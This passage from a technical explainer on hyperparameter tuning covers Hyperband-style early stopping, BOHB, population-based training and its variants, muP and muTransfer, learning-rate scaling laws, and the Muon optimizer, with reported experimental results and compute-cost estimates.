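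Vizier was at a disadvantage in this comparison, however. Its early-stopping code had a bug at the time, so the team ran it without early stopping. Some settings also gave perplexities far above the average, which distorted Vizier's predictions even after the team capped the scores at 1,000. ASHA only uses rankings, so the size of a bad loss doesn't affect which runs it continues.

### How BOHB adds a Bayesian model

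Hyperband draws its settings at random, so it never learns which regions of the search space are promising. BOHB, short for Bayesian optimization and Hyperband (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018), keeps Hyperband's brackets but chooses most settings with a model much like the tree-structured Parzen estimator. Unlike that estimator, BOHB's model estimates the density of good settings across all hyperparameters jointly, so it can capture interactions that the original misses.

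BOHB fits its model to the longest trials for which it has enough results. As more long trials finish, it bases new suggestions on those instead of the short ones. It still draws a fixed share of settings at random, in case the model is wrong.

In one set of tests, Falkner and colleagues used BOHB to tune six hyperparameters of small networks. So that they could repeat the tests many times, they used a model to predict each trial's result instead of training the network. Hyperband was at first about three times faster than random search, but random search had nearly caught up by the end. BOHB reached Hyperband's final result 100 times faster than Hyperband did.

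The last experiment in the BOHB paper tuned four hyperparameters of an image classifier with about 8.5 million parameters. The search took 33 GPU-days and produced a model with a 2.78% error rate. Two recent searches over network designs had reached 2.4% and 2.1%, but they used larger networks and took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU-days. BOHB used far less compute than those searches, but still as much as roughly 57 full-length training runs, each of which took about 7 hours on two GPUs.

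The Bayesian model doesn't always help. In Li and colleagues' 2018 tests with 25 machines, BOHB ended with a slightly better setting than ASHA on one task. On the other task, it did worse than plain successive halving because its model favoured settings that were slow to train, so fewer trials finished.

### When early results mislead

All these methods depend on short trials ranking settings in roughly the same order as full runs. *PriorBand* (2023) measures this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. It considers a tuning problem well suited to early stopping if the ranking at 10% of the full length has a correlation of at least 0.8 with the final ranking.

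The ranking of methods changes when their learning curves cross. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested successive halving on two groups of machine-learning methods, one whose curves rarely cross and one whose curves often do. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best method in the first group. It did so less often in the second, and its choices were further from the best.

Successive halving also never resumes a trial it has stopped. *FlexHB* (2024) found that the method stopped a considerable share of trials in the good part of the search space while letting some poor ones continue. To correct this, FlexHB keeps the results of stopped trials and ranks them alongside the current ones, so that a stopped trial can resume.

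The learning rate is especially prone to this problem. A high rate keeps the weights noisy until the schedule lowers the rate, so a short trial may favour one that is too low for the full run. Rankings of optimizers can also reverse late in training.

Hyperband and BOHB always run a few random settings at full length, which gives some protection when short trials are misleading. But Falkner and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, BOHB with five brackets and a third of its settings drawn at random could still be up to 15 times slower than random search.

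### Population-based training

Successive halving discards the weights of every model it stops and keeps each setting fixed throughout a trial. Population-based training, or PBT, changes both. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, describe a procedure with four parts:

1. Train $N$ models in parallel, each with its own starting settings.
2. Evaluate them at regular intervals on the measure that matters, such as a game score.
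3. Exploit: if a model is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a random model from the top 20%.
4. Explore: multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, or draw a new value, and continue training from the copied weights.

The 20% rule is one of several versions. In another, each model is compared with one other chosen at random, and is replaced by a copy of it only if a statistical test shows that the other is better. The models don't have to wait for one another, and no central program has to direct them.

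The team illustrated the method with a toy problem that has only two weights and two workers. The goal is to maximize

$$Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$$

but the workers can't follow the gradient of $Q$. They can only follow the gradient of a substitute with two hyperparameters:

$$\hat Q = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$$

Both workers start at $\theta_0 = \theta_1 = 0.9$, where $Q$ is −0.42. One uses $h = (1, 0)$ and can only shrink $\theta_0$, while the other uses $h = (0, 1)$ and can only shrink $\theta_1$. Without PBT, each removes one of the two errors and gets stuck at a $Q$ of about 0.4. With PBT, the weaker worker copies the better one's position every four steps and slightly changes its own $h$. The workers can then build on each other's progress and reach the maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain came from copying, and perturbing the hyperparameters added only a little.

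The 2017 experiments compared PBT with the same number of models trained without it. The baseline for the games was random search. For translation, it was a schedule tuned heavily by hand and with Bayesian optimization, and for image generation, it was the best of several hand-designed schedules.

| Task | Models | Measure | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D mazes and similar worlds | 40 | % of human score | 93 | 106 |
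| Atari, 4 games | 80 | % of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | % of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score (quality and variety) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The gains were large on Atari and small in translation. Both sides of each comparison used about the same compute, so the gains were in quality and training took no less compute. On Atari, populations of ten or fewer models gave erratic and sometimes poor results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains.

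### Why PBT finds schedules

A model that remains at the end of PBT has usually been copied from a series of earlier models that trained with different settings, so its training has followed a schedule of settings. Searching for schedules with ordinary trials would be impractical, because three possible learning rates at each of ten points in a run give 59,049 schedules to test. PBT tests each change on models that are already partly trained, without restarting training.

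In the translation experiment, population based training found a learning rate that started small, jumped a thousandfold and then decayed, much like the hand-tuned schedule. On a maze level in DeepMind Lab, it gradually lengthened the stretch of experience the agent learned from at each update, which helped the agent remember where the goal was.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the schedule itself mattered by training new agents on DeepMind Lab with PBT's final settings, held fixed throughout. These agents did worse than those trained with full PBT. Changing settings during training is particularly useful in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions, because its data changes as its behaviour improves.

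Copying weights also means that when one agent finds a useful strategy by chance, others soon inherit it, whatever their learning rates. On DeepMind Lab, copying only weights helped somewhat, but copying both weights and settings worked best.

### Greedy choices and the FIRE PBT repair

PBT ranks models by their current scores, which can be a poor guide to their later scores. Lowering the learning rate usually improves a model immediately, so models with lower rates win the early comparisons. PBT then copies them across the whole population, and the learning rate collapses much too early.

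In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) ran population based training (PBT) with 50 workers on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task. They then trained a new network from scratch with the schedule PBT had found. It reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for a network trained with a hand-tuned schedule.

FIRE PBT fixes this by dividing the workers into groups. One group is still selected by current accuracy and soon settles on low learning rates. The next group keeps higher rates. Extra workers, called evaluators, test its potential by copying the weights of high-rate models and training them at the low rate. FIRE PBT then ranks the high-rate models by how fast their evaluators improve from the same level of accuracy. If an evaluator improves clearly faster than the best low-rate model, the low-rate model copies the evaluator's weights.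 The final network has then trained at a high rate first and a low rate later, as in a good schedule.

With 50 workers, FIRE PBT found a schedule that reached 76.5%, about as good as the existing hand-designed one. One training run took about 4 core-days on Google's TPU chips, so the search took about 200 core-days, fifty times the compute of a single run. Such a search could still save staff time on a new task for which nobody has a good schedule.

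FIRE PBT assumes that the faster-improving of two similar models will end up better. Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, consider this a strong assumption and prefer to wait and see which model does better. They train 32 agents in four groups, which select their winners at different intervals, from every million steps to every 50 million. When an agent in a fast-selecting group falls behind one in a slower group, it copies that agent's weights and settings. An agent in a slower group copies only the weights from a faster one, so that it doesn't inherit a learning rate that has shrunk too far. On simulated robots, this gave better long-run results than ordinary PBT, which can eventually fall behind random search.

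PBT also has a mixed record against early stopping. In Li and colleagues' 2018 tests on one machine, ASHA was about three times faster than PBT on one image task and roughly matched it on the other. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) compared a later PBT variant with DEHB, a method from the Hyperband family, at 64 runs each. On a simulated running robot, DEHB's settings scored 8,039 on new random seeds, compared with 6,904 for the baseline and 456 for the PBT variant's settings. On a simulated walking ant, DEHB's settings scored 4,696 and the PBT variant's scored 3,196, but scores varied so much between repetitions that the difference may be chance.

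The settings that random search chose for the running robot scored 7,891 on the seeds used for tuning but only 950 on new ones. When results are this noisy, any method that picks the highest-scoring settings will be choosing them partly for their luck.

### What full-size copies would cost

PBT trains $N$ models at once, so it takes about as long as one training run but uses the compute of $N$ runs. For a final run of a million GPU-hours, a population of 20 would use 20 million. If the schedule it finds gives a compute speedup of 1.1, each later run saves about 91,000 GPU-hours, so a team would have to reuse the schedule in about 209 later runs to recover the extra 19 million.

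By the six-operations estimate, training Imbue's 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens took about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Training 20 copies would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$, enough to train a single model with around 310 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. A developer with that much compute would need a very good reason to train 20 copies of the smaller model instead.

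Early stopping greatly reduces the compute needed for a search, but a full-size search still uses too much. In the 81-setting example with resumed trials, 81 of the 297 units go into fully training the winner. The remaining 216 units equal 2.7 final runs. To break even with a speedup of 1.1, the search can use only 9% of a final run, or about 7 units. That is enough for seven extra trials, each stopped after 1/81 of the full length, when their ranking is least reliable.

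As with Bayesian search, that leaves proxy models and short stages of training.

### Where PBT is used now

PBT became known through games. It was used in training agents that reached human level in Quake III Capture the Flag and grandmaster level in StarCraft II, both in 2019. It is still used mainly in reinforcement learning. Doulazmi and colleagues describe it as popular in that field and cite uses up to 2025. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of how such populations evolve, includes a reinforcement-learning experiment with 500 agents.

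Language models now go through reinforcement learning too, after pretraining. The model attempts puzzles, programming tasks or other problems, a program or another model checks the results, and training reinforces the successful attempts. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) say PBT had seen little use at this stage. They tested it on models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights. In most tests, eight copies ran for 66 hours on four GPUs each, a total of 2,112 GPU-hours. They compared PBT with eight independent runs that used the same compute.

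The team had to adapt PBT to this kind of training. Some settings make a training step much slower than others, so the method compares models that have trained for the same amount of time. Test scores are noisy, so it replaces only models that are far behind the best. Models that are moderately behind keep their weights and get new settings.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the 4-billion-parameter model. "Best" is the model that scored highest on separate validation tasks, the one a team would normally keep.

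| Test | Average, independent | Average, PBT | Best, independent | Best, PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles), tuned start | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Enigmata, poor start | 40.9 | 76.4 | 45.9 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron (science, mathematics, code) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld (using apps), normal | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

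PBT raised the average every time, but the "best" columns matter more to a team that needs only one model. Every row except the second started from hand-tuned settings. In those rows, the gain for the best model ranges from about eight points on the normal AppWorld tasks to almost nothing on Enigmata, and on the AppWorld challenge the best independent run scored higher. A team that already has good settings for puzzles like Enigmata would therefore pay for eight runs of 264 GPU-hours each to gain two or three points over a typical single run.

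The case for PBT is much stronger when the starting settings are poor. The independent runs improved at first and then got steadily worse, while the PBT population recovered. As in the toy example, copying accounted for most of the gain: without any changes to the settings, the average still rose from 40.9% to 70.1%. The best PBT model from the poor start came within 1.3 points of the best independent model from the tuned start. The team had found those tuned settings by hand over a series of trial runs, work that a PBT population could replace.

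## How are settings chosen for a model too large to train twice?

A full-size trial costs as much as the final run, so developers of the largest models tune a much smaller version, called a proxy model, and use its settings for the full-size one. But the best settings change with size, and a learning rate that suits a small network can make a large one diverge.

The maximal update parametrization (muP) aims to keep the best settings the same at every model size by rescaling the network and its optimizer. The alternative is to find the best settings at several small sizes, fit a formula to the trend, and extrapolate to the target size.

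### Why wider networks need a lower learning rate

A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer, which is also the number of inputs each neuron in the next layer adds up. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) used SGD to train small image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192. The best learning rate fell roughly tenfold from the narrowest network to the widest. When used on the widest network, the narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results or made training diverge.

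This happens because the effects of training updates add up faster than those of random weights. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms partly cancel, and a sum of $n$ terms grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. Standard initialization (the choice of random starting weights) compensates by scaling the weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. But training updates push the neuron's output in the same direction, so their combined effect grows with $n$.

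Adam and AdamW move each weight by about $\eta$ per step, so one step changes a neuron's output by an amount roughly proportional to $n\eta$. To keep that change constant as $n$ grows, the learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/n$. Increasing the width from 256 to 8,192 multiplies $n$ by 32, so the learning rate for the hidden layers must be divided by 32. The tenfold shift above came from SGD with one learning rate for the whole network, so the two figures needn't match.

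The same cut would be wrong for a language model's input layer. That layer is a table with a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. The model looks up one row instead of adding up $n$ inputs, so widening the network doesn't magnify the updates. With a single learning rate for all layers, a developer has to choose between unstable hidden layers and embeddings that barely change during training.

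### What muP changes

muP gives each type of layer its own rule. The table shows what happens to the starting weights and the Adam learning rate when a network becomes 32 times wider.

| Layer | Starting weights, standard | Starting weights, muP | Learning rate, standard | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (embeddings) | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | 5.7 times smaller | 5.7 times smaller | unchanged | 32 times lower |
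| Output | 5.7 times smaller | 32 times smaller | unchanged | 32 times lower |

muP also changes attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each token draws on the others. The model scores a pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of $d$ numbers entry by entry and adding the products. Standard models divide this sum by $\sqrt{d}$, but muP divides it by $d$ because the two lists become correlated during training and their products stop cancelling.

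Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has one input, $n$ hidden neurons and one output. Its output is $f(x) = (v \cdot u)\,x$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of $n$ weights. Under standard initialization, the entries of $u$ have a typical size of 1 and those of $v$ a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. One step of SGD with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u$ to $v$ and $\theta v$ to $u$, where $\theta$ depends on the data. The output becomes:

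$$f(x) = (v \cdot u + \theta\, u \cdot u + \theta\, v \cdot v + \theta^2\, u \cdot v)\,x$$

The term $u \cdot u$ is the sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$. A single step therefore changes the output by about $256\,\theta x$ at width 256 and $8{,}192\,\theta x$ at width 8,192. With SGD, muP initializes the entries of $v$ at a size of $1/n$ and uses a learning rate of $1/n$ for $v$ and $n$ for $u$. The two middle terms become $\theta\,(u \cdot u)/n$ and $\theta n\,(v \cdot v)$, which are both about $\theta$ at any width.

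In the image-classifier test, the best learning rate for a muP network of width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Most of the evidence for such transfer is experimental. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof came in 2026 and covers only linear networks.

### Copying settings from a small model

The tuning method built on muP is called muTransfer, and it has three steps:

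1. Set up the target model in muP.
2. Tune a smaller version of it.
3. Copy the settings to the target.

Yang and colleagues compared muTransfer with direct tuning on a translation task, using the same amount of compute for each search. Direct tuning ran five random trials of a model with 40 million parameters, while muTransfer ran 64 trials of a version a quarter as wide. Over 25 runs of each search, the median translation score was 35.33 with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference was larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. Copying settings from the small model without muP made training diverge.

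They then tuned BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, using a proxy with 13 million. They ran 256 random trials on the proxy, each for a tenth as many steps as the final run. The search used about as much compute as pretraining BERT-large once. The resulting model had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. The search would roughly double the compute for a team that wanted only one BERT-large, but it also provided settings for the smaller BERT-base.

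The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proxy had the same depth but a width of 256 instead of 4,096, which left about 40 million parameters. The team ran 350 trials on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion, while the final run used 300 billion. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the search cost as a share of the final run was:

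$$\frac{40\text{M} \times (350 \times 4\text{B} + 117 \times 16\text{B})}{6.7\text{B} \times 300\text{B}} \approx 0.065$$

Yang and colleagues report that the search used 7% as much compute as the final run. A short trial used about 0.008% of the final run's compute and a long one about 0.03%, so the team could run 467 trials, 101 of which diverged. To save as much compute as the search used, the settings would have to speed up the final run by a factor of about 1.07.

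The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98 and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model twice its size. As a control, the team retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with its original settings and got a loss of 2.03. However, they mistakenly gave the control an older way of representing token positions. They also trained it in 16-bit arithmetic, but trained the tuned model in 32-bit because it kept diverging in 16-bit. The experiment shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller can work well, but not how much of the 0.05 reduction in loss came from them.

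### Fitting a formula instead

muP requires changes to the model's code. The rival method leaves the network alone and measures how its best settings move. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models for this purpose, using nearly a million GPU-hours. For each combination of model size and data, they tried a grid of learning rates and batch sizes and looked for the lowest loss. On logarithmic axes, the best values lay close to straight lines, which means they follow power laws:

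$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}\,D^{0.307}, \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, $D$ the number of training tokens, $\eta$ the best peak learning rate and $B$ the best batch size in tokens. The team, mostly from the Chinese company StepFun, calls this the Step Law. Doubling the model's size lowers the best learning rate by 39%. Doubling the data raises the best learning rate by 24% and the best batch size by 49%.

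The AI company DeepSeek had published a simpler version in 2024 for its model DeepSeek LLM. It depends only on the total compute, $C$, and Li, Zheng and colleagues give it as:

$$\eta = 0.3188\,C^{-0.125}, \qquad B = 0.292\,C^{0.3271}$$

This formula gives the same result for a small model trained on a lot of data and a large one trained on little, if both use the same compute.

To test the formulas, the StepFun team trained 120 models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, a size it had left out of the fit. The Step Law gives a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens, which led to a loss 0.09% above the best found. DeepSeek's formula gives about 0.0008 and 1.8 million tokens, which led to a loss 0.93% above the best. The comparison favours the Step Law because the team lowered the learning rate to nearly zero by the end of each run, whereas most of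 the older formulas came from runs that ended at a fixed fraction of the peak. The team's tests show that ending at a tenth of the peak lowers the best peak rate.

Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, fitted another scaling law for a European project and compared it with earlier ones. The table applies four such laws to the same billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

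| Law | Best learning rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Porian (2024) | $3.7\,N^{-0.36}$ | 0.0021 |
| Step Law (2025) | $1.79\,N^{-0.713}\,D^{0.307}$ | 0.0016 |
| DeepSeek (2024) | $0.3188\,C^{-0.125}$ | 0.0008 |
| OpenEuroLLM (2026) | $0.371\,N^{-0.417}\,D^{0.0862}$ | 0.0006 |

The highest prediction is more than three times the lowest. Each law describes the schedule, data and architecture it was fitted on, so using it for a different setup is risky. Within its own setup, a law can be reasonably accurate. When Ajroldi and colleagues tested their predictions on a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had left out of the fit, the learning rates were off by 37% on average and the batch sizes by 22%. Those errors are smaller than the factor-of-two errors that raised the loss only slightly in Bergsma and colleagues' test.

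The laws seem to conflict on whether more data calls for a higher or lower learning rate. Ajroldi and colleagues found that the best rate falls as the data grows if the batch size is fixed, but rises if developers also enlarge the batch to its new best size, because larger batches allow larger steps. The distinction matters because the hardware often determines the batch size, and the size that works best when tuned together with the learning rate can be too small to keep modern chips busy. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* takes a related approach with a 2026 scaling law that treats the number of steps and the batch size as separate quantities and correctly predicts that the best batch size grows with the amount of data.

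Fitting such a law from scratch takes a lot of compute. If the Step Law gave a speedup of 1.1, it would take about 11 final runs of a million GPU-hours each to save as much compute as the study used. Other developers can use the published formula without repeating the study, but only if it fits their models.

### Which method works better?

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. To fit a formula, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens each. For muTransfer, they tuned a 2-billion-parameter proxy. They then used each method's settings to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens.

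The fitted formula did better at both sizes. After a last phase of training on better data, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 42.2% for the muTransfer version. On a Chinese counterpart, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%. These gaps are modest and come from one pair of models. If the team trained all four small sizes at all seven learning rates it lists, fitting the formula took about as much compute as the 12-billion-parameter run.

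muP may have lost its advantage because newer networks are more stable. Many now include QK-norm, a step that keeps the numbers behind the attention scores at a steady size. With QK-norm, Zhou, Xing and colleagues found no sign that attention scores blew up as standard models became wider. When they removed it, the instability returned. Tuning the learning rate separately for each type of layer also made almost no difference to the loss.

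*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) traces most of muP's benefit with AdamW to one change, a higher learning rate for the embeddings. In a standard network, this rate is too low, which causes instability. Raising it in proportion to the network's width made training much smoother and improved hyperparameter transfer. If this holds widely, developers could get most of the benefit without adopting the rest of muP.

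New architectures are another obstacle, because someone has to work out the right scaling for each new kind of layer. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works it out for grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention layer share some of their calculations.

Developers have used several methods. OpenAI gave larger versions of GPT-3 lower learning rates. Google trained its T5 models, from 220 million to 11 billion parameters, with one fixed set of hyperparameters. Yang and colleagues suggest that this worked partly because T5's optimizer, Adafactor, scales its updates in a way closer to muP than Adam's. DeepSeek fitted power laws for DeepSeek LLM, and Imbue extrapolated trends from its small CARBS trials. Zhou, Xing and colleagues describe muTransfer as widely adopted, but developers of closed models seldom publish how they chose their settings, so outsiders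 can't tell which method is most common for the largest models.

### Bayesian and bandit search on the proxy

muP and power laws determine how settings carry over to a larger model. Someone still has to find good settings for the small one, and this is where the older search tools come in. Yang and colleagues used random or grid search to keep their experiments simple, but they point out that Bayesian and bandit methods would work on the proxy too.

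Bayesian search can also reduce the compute needed to fit the power laws. *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (Chen, Ament and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Gaussian process that predicts the loss from the model's size, the amount of data and the learning rate. The method draws many plausible loss curves from it and finds the best learning rate on each one at several model sizes. The spread of these learning rates across the curves shows how uncertain the power law still is. The method then runs the trial expected to reduce that uncertainty most per unit of compute, usually on a small model. The search can stop once the prediction for the target size is precise enough.

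In tests that included real language models with 9 million to 600 million parameters, this method found accurate laws with less than a tenth of the compute grid search needed. A tenth of the compute used for the Step Law would still be about 100,000 GPU-hours.

*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) reports using 10 to 100 times less compute to fit laws that predict a model's loss. The team simulated the search on existing collections of completed runs and hasn't tested it in a new study. The largest savings reduce accuracy. With 1% of the full grid's compute, the predicted loss for a run of $10^{25}$ operations differed from the full grid's prediction by 1.1% on average. On a loss of 2, that is a difference of 0.02, which is larger than the increase in loss from doubling the best learning rate in Bergsma and colleagues' test. With 10% of the compute,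 the predictions differed by 0.04%.

Developers can also use small-scale trials to tune reinforcement learning on language models, shrinking both the model and the length of each trial. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) calls this joint-fidelity search. The method runs trials on a small model from the same family as the target. It uses a Gaussian process to propose settings based on the expected improvement and the compute each trial would need, and successive halving to decide how long each trial runs. It stops a trial early if the model drifts too quickly from its starting point or its rewards collapse, and resumes promising trials from saved copies.

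Each trial was up to 14.9 times cheaper than with existing methods. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. All three searches had the same time budget.

| Settings from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 58.6% | 75.9% |
| Random search | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| BOHB | 71.8% | 78.1% |
| Joint-fidelity search | 73.0% | 79.7% |

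Most of the gain on the Llama model came from doing any tuning at all, and BOHB already achieved much of it. Joint-fidelity search added 1.2 points on the Llama model and 1.5 on the Qwen model, though BOHB did better on one of the Qwen model's four tests.

### Starting from a trained model

Developers often continue pretraining an existing model on new text, for example to make it better at mathematics. Laws fitted to models trained from scratch don't apply directly, because the existing model has already learned part of what the new text contains.

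Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, handle this by converting the model's existing knowledge into compute. They first train proxies with 100 million and 500 million parameters on the new text. This gives a curve of loss against compute, along with the best learning rate and batch size at each point. They then measure the large model's starting loss on the new text, $L_{\text{init}}$, and use the curve to estimate how much compute a fresh model would need to reach it:

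$$C_{\text{pre}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{L_{\text{init}} - L_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $L_0$, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are constants from the fitted curve, and $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. The team adds the planned compute to $C_{\text{pre}}$ to find a point on the curve, then reads the settings from that point.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, $C_{\text{pre}}$ was $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations and the planned run added $2.1 \times 10^{21}$. The method gave a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 768. The resulting model averaged 51.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 47.6 for a learning rate ten times higher and 51.0 for a rate of 0.00003, so settings near the prediction did almost as well. The method used 70–90% less compute than grid search. It is therefore mainly useful for avoiding bad settings without a large search, since the final model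 is hardly better than one trained with a decent guess.

### What doesn't carry over

Yang and colleagues don't expect muTransfer to work well for settings such as dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and weight decay, or for fine-tuning on small data sets. These settings partly serve to stop a network from memorizing its training data. How much of this a model needs depends on both its size and the amount of data, but muP accounts only for size. The researchers also warn that a new kind of data may require a new search.

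Settings tuned on short training runs may also be wrong for long ones. In the GPT-3 experiment, the best settings were similar in trials with 4 billion and 16 billion tokens, so the team used them for a run of 300 billion. Zhou, Xing and colleagues later found that, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate is proportional to $D^{-0.35}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. If that held for GPT-3, the best rate for the final run would be almost two-thirds lower than for a 16-billion-token trial. They also cite research suggesting that muTransfer helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust the weight decay.

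Proxy trials can also mislead if they leave out the end of the schedule, when the learning rate falls. In experiments by Ajroldi and colleagues, models with higher learning rates generally improved more during this phase, so comparing them before it would make the higher rates look worse than they are. The final parts of runs used about 79% of the team's compute.

Transfer is least reliable in preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tuned five Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. On conversation tests, the ranking of settings was similar for the two smallest models and similar among the three largest, but it tended to reverse between the two groups. Changing the training data could alter the ranking just as much.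 For the two largest models, the best settings on one data set were the worst of the nine tested on another.

Mahadik and colleagues chose better settings by partly training the larger model than by copying them from a smaller one. When they copied the 1.7-billion-parameter model's best settings to the 4-billion-parameter model, they got the worst result of the nine settings. When they instead trained the larger model for 30% of the full length with each setting and picked the leader, they found the best one. Preference tuning is short enough to make this affordable, but 30% of a large pretraining run would cost far too much.

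They also simulated several search methods on these models. TPE, ASHA and BOHB usually found slightly better settings than random search when there was enough compute for about 16 full runs. With only enough for two, none had a detectable advantage, because the compute generally ran out before they could use the results of their early trials.

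## How much faster can a better update rule make training?

A better optimizer could reach the same loss with less training than a well-tuned existing one, which would further cut the compute of the final run. Careful tests of new optimizers have found smaller gains than their designers often claim. Those claims have often been speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, which would save 29% to 50% of the training tokens.

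A fair test has the same requirements whether a person, a search program or a neural network designed the update rule. Both optimizers need equally careful tuning. Both runs have to finish, because rankings can change as the learning rate falls. The test should also measure time or compute, since an elaborate rule takes longer over each step. If a new rule has a token speedup of $s$ and lengthens each step by a fraction $c$, its speedup in time is

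$$\frac{s}{1+c}$$

A token speedup of 1.4 with steps that take 10% longer is a time speedup of 1.27, which saves 21% of the time.

### From single weights to whole matrices

AdamW scales the step for each weight separately. But most weights in a language model belong to matrices, and the gradient for a matrix is itself a matrix, which a standard method called singular value decomposition splits into patterns of different strengths. Here is a small example:

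$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix} = 9\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} + 1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first pattern responds to the sum of the layer's two inputs and the second to their difference. SGD would move the weights nine times as far along the first pattern as along the second. AdamW's first step moves all four weights by the same amount, so it moves them only along the first pattern.

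Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives both patterns a strength of 1. For any weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, its update is:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,G_t, \qquad M_t = U\Sigma V^\top$$
$$W_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_t - \eta\, s\, U V^\top$$

$M_t$ is a running average of the gradient, as in AdamW. $U$ and $V$ hold the patterns in $M_t$, and $\Sigma$ holds their strengths. Orthogonalization drops $\Sigma$, which sets every strength to 1. The constant $s$ depends on the matrix's shape. Muon may succeed because it learns rare cases better, an explanation that *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites from earlier research. Rare cases plausibly leave only weak patterns in the gradient.

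Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with the Newton-Schulz iteration. It first divides $M_t$ by its overall size, so that no strength exceeds 1, and then usually repeats this formula five times:

$$X_{k+1} = 3.4445\,X_k - 4.7750\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + 2.0315\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$

The formula needs only matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very quickly. It leaves the patterns alone and changes each strength $x$ to $3.4445x - 4.7750x^3 + 2.0315x^5$, so a weak pattern grows more than threefold at each pass. The two patterns in the example develop like this:

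| Passes | Stronger pattern | Weaker pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The strengths never settle at exactly 1, but they end up nearly equal, which seems to be good enough. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the chip company NVIDIA, found that exact orthogonalization lowered the loss only slightly.

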